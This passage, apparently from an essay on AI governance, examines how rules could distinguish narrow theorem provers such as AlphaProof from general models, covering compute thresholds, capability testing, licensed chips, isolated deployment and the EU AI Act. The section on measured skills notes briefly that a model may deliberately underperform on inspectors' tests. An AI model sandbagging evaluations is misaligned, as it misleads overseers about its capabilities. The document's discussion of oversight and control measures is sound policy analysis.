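**Computing power** is the easiest property to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose locating these chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. The general model fails this check if its training exceeded the limit. For example, the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft treaty would prohibit training similar models.

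A specialised prover may fail too. Here is a rough estimate for AlphaProof, which assumes that each chip performed 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

```
main training loop     80,000 TPU-days  ≈  0.7 × 10²⁴ operations
problem translation   100,000 TPU-days  ≈  0.9 × 10²⁴ operations
total                                   ≈  1.6 × 10²⁴ operations
```

Under the treaty's thresholds, AlphaProof would need approval if only the training loop counts, and would be illegal if the translation counts too. NanoProof took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a 17,000th of AlphaProof's training loop, and would not need approval.

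Aguirre's method of counting compute is stricter. Keep The Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* includes every computation whose result could have changed the model's output, including those used to prepare data. Read literally, this would add Gemini's training to AlphaProof's total, because a different Gemini would have produced different practice problems. This closes a loophole, but hardly any prover built with help from a general model would then count as small.

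A limit on computing also doesn't measure how narrow a model is, since a small general model can stay under the limit. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Aguirre acknowledges that regulators may have to adjust their limits, as do Scher and colleagues.

**Measured skills.** Inspectors could test a system on subjects such as biology, hacking and persuasion, and call it narrow if it scores below a set level. The general model again doesn't count as narrow. This definition is closest to what people worry about, but low scores are hard to interpret. A model may deliberately do badly, and a prover that writes only Lean can't take most tests. Inspectors would therefore have to train a copy of the system on each subject for a fixed time and measure how quickly it improves. This would be expensive and require the developer to give inspectors access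 to the model itself.

**Deployment.** The law could regulate what an owner lets a model do, regardless of its capabilities. A general model would then comply if it ran on isolated computers that release only checked proofs. Inspectors could examine the checker, the network connections and the output records. Chips could help enforce the limits. Aguirre describes hardware that connects only to approved chips, and licences that allow a fixed amount of computing before they need renewal. A regulator could stop the model by refusing to renew its licence.

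A rule that restricts how a general model is deployed has to include protection against theft and continuing inspection, because a thief who copies the model gets all its abilities and the owner can quickly remove the restrictions. Such a rule would be the most practical choice for people who want the mathematical results soon, since the best provers are general models. People who want to prevent the creation of powerful general AI would need a rule about training.

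### Present rules and public money

The European Union's AI Act already distinguishes general-purpose models from others, mainly by their abilities. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. Such a model therefore still counts as general-purpose even if its provider sells only proofs.

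Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that does only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is exempt. AlphaProof exceeds 10²³ operations by the estimate above but would probably be exempt because its tasks are also narrow. It is less clear whether a prover like Aristotle would be exempt, because it also answers in ordinary language.

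Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce serious dangers. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, so they would not cover a specialised prover that found a practical attack on a widely used encryption system, although it could do more damage than many chatbots. An exemption for narrow AI therefore needs to exclude systems that work on dangerous subjects.

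Public funders have so far funded AI for mathematics without requiring it to be narrow. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics) to create an AI "co-author" for mathematicians that breaks problems into useful lemmas and translates between ordinary and formal mathematics. This co-author could be a specialised prover or a general model with tools. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning grant shows the risk of funding specialised AI when general models are improving so fast.

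Aguirre wants the US government to spend much more on controllable technology. He suggests a large programme to prove that AI systems have particular features, such as a working off-switch, and a national effort to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form. Both narrow and general provers would be useful for these projects, so a funder wouldn't have to define "narrow" first.

Proposals to slow AI down may not need a definition of narrowness. Clark reports on a 2026 statement in which about 1,337 employees, including senior staff at the major Western AI companies, ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement concerns AI that builds AI, so it doesn't seem to cover a system that proves theorems about fluids or checks a compiler. It might cover the same system if the owner used it to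 design better training methods. Inspectors would then have to know which theorems a company was trying to prove, and companies usually keep that secret.
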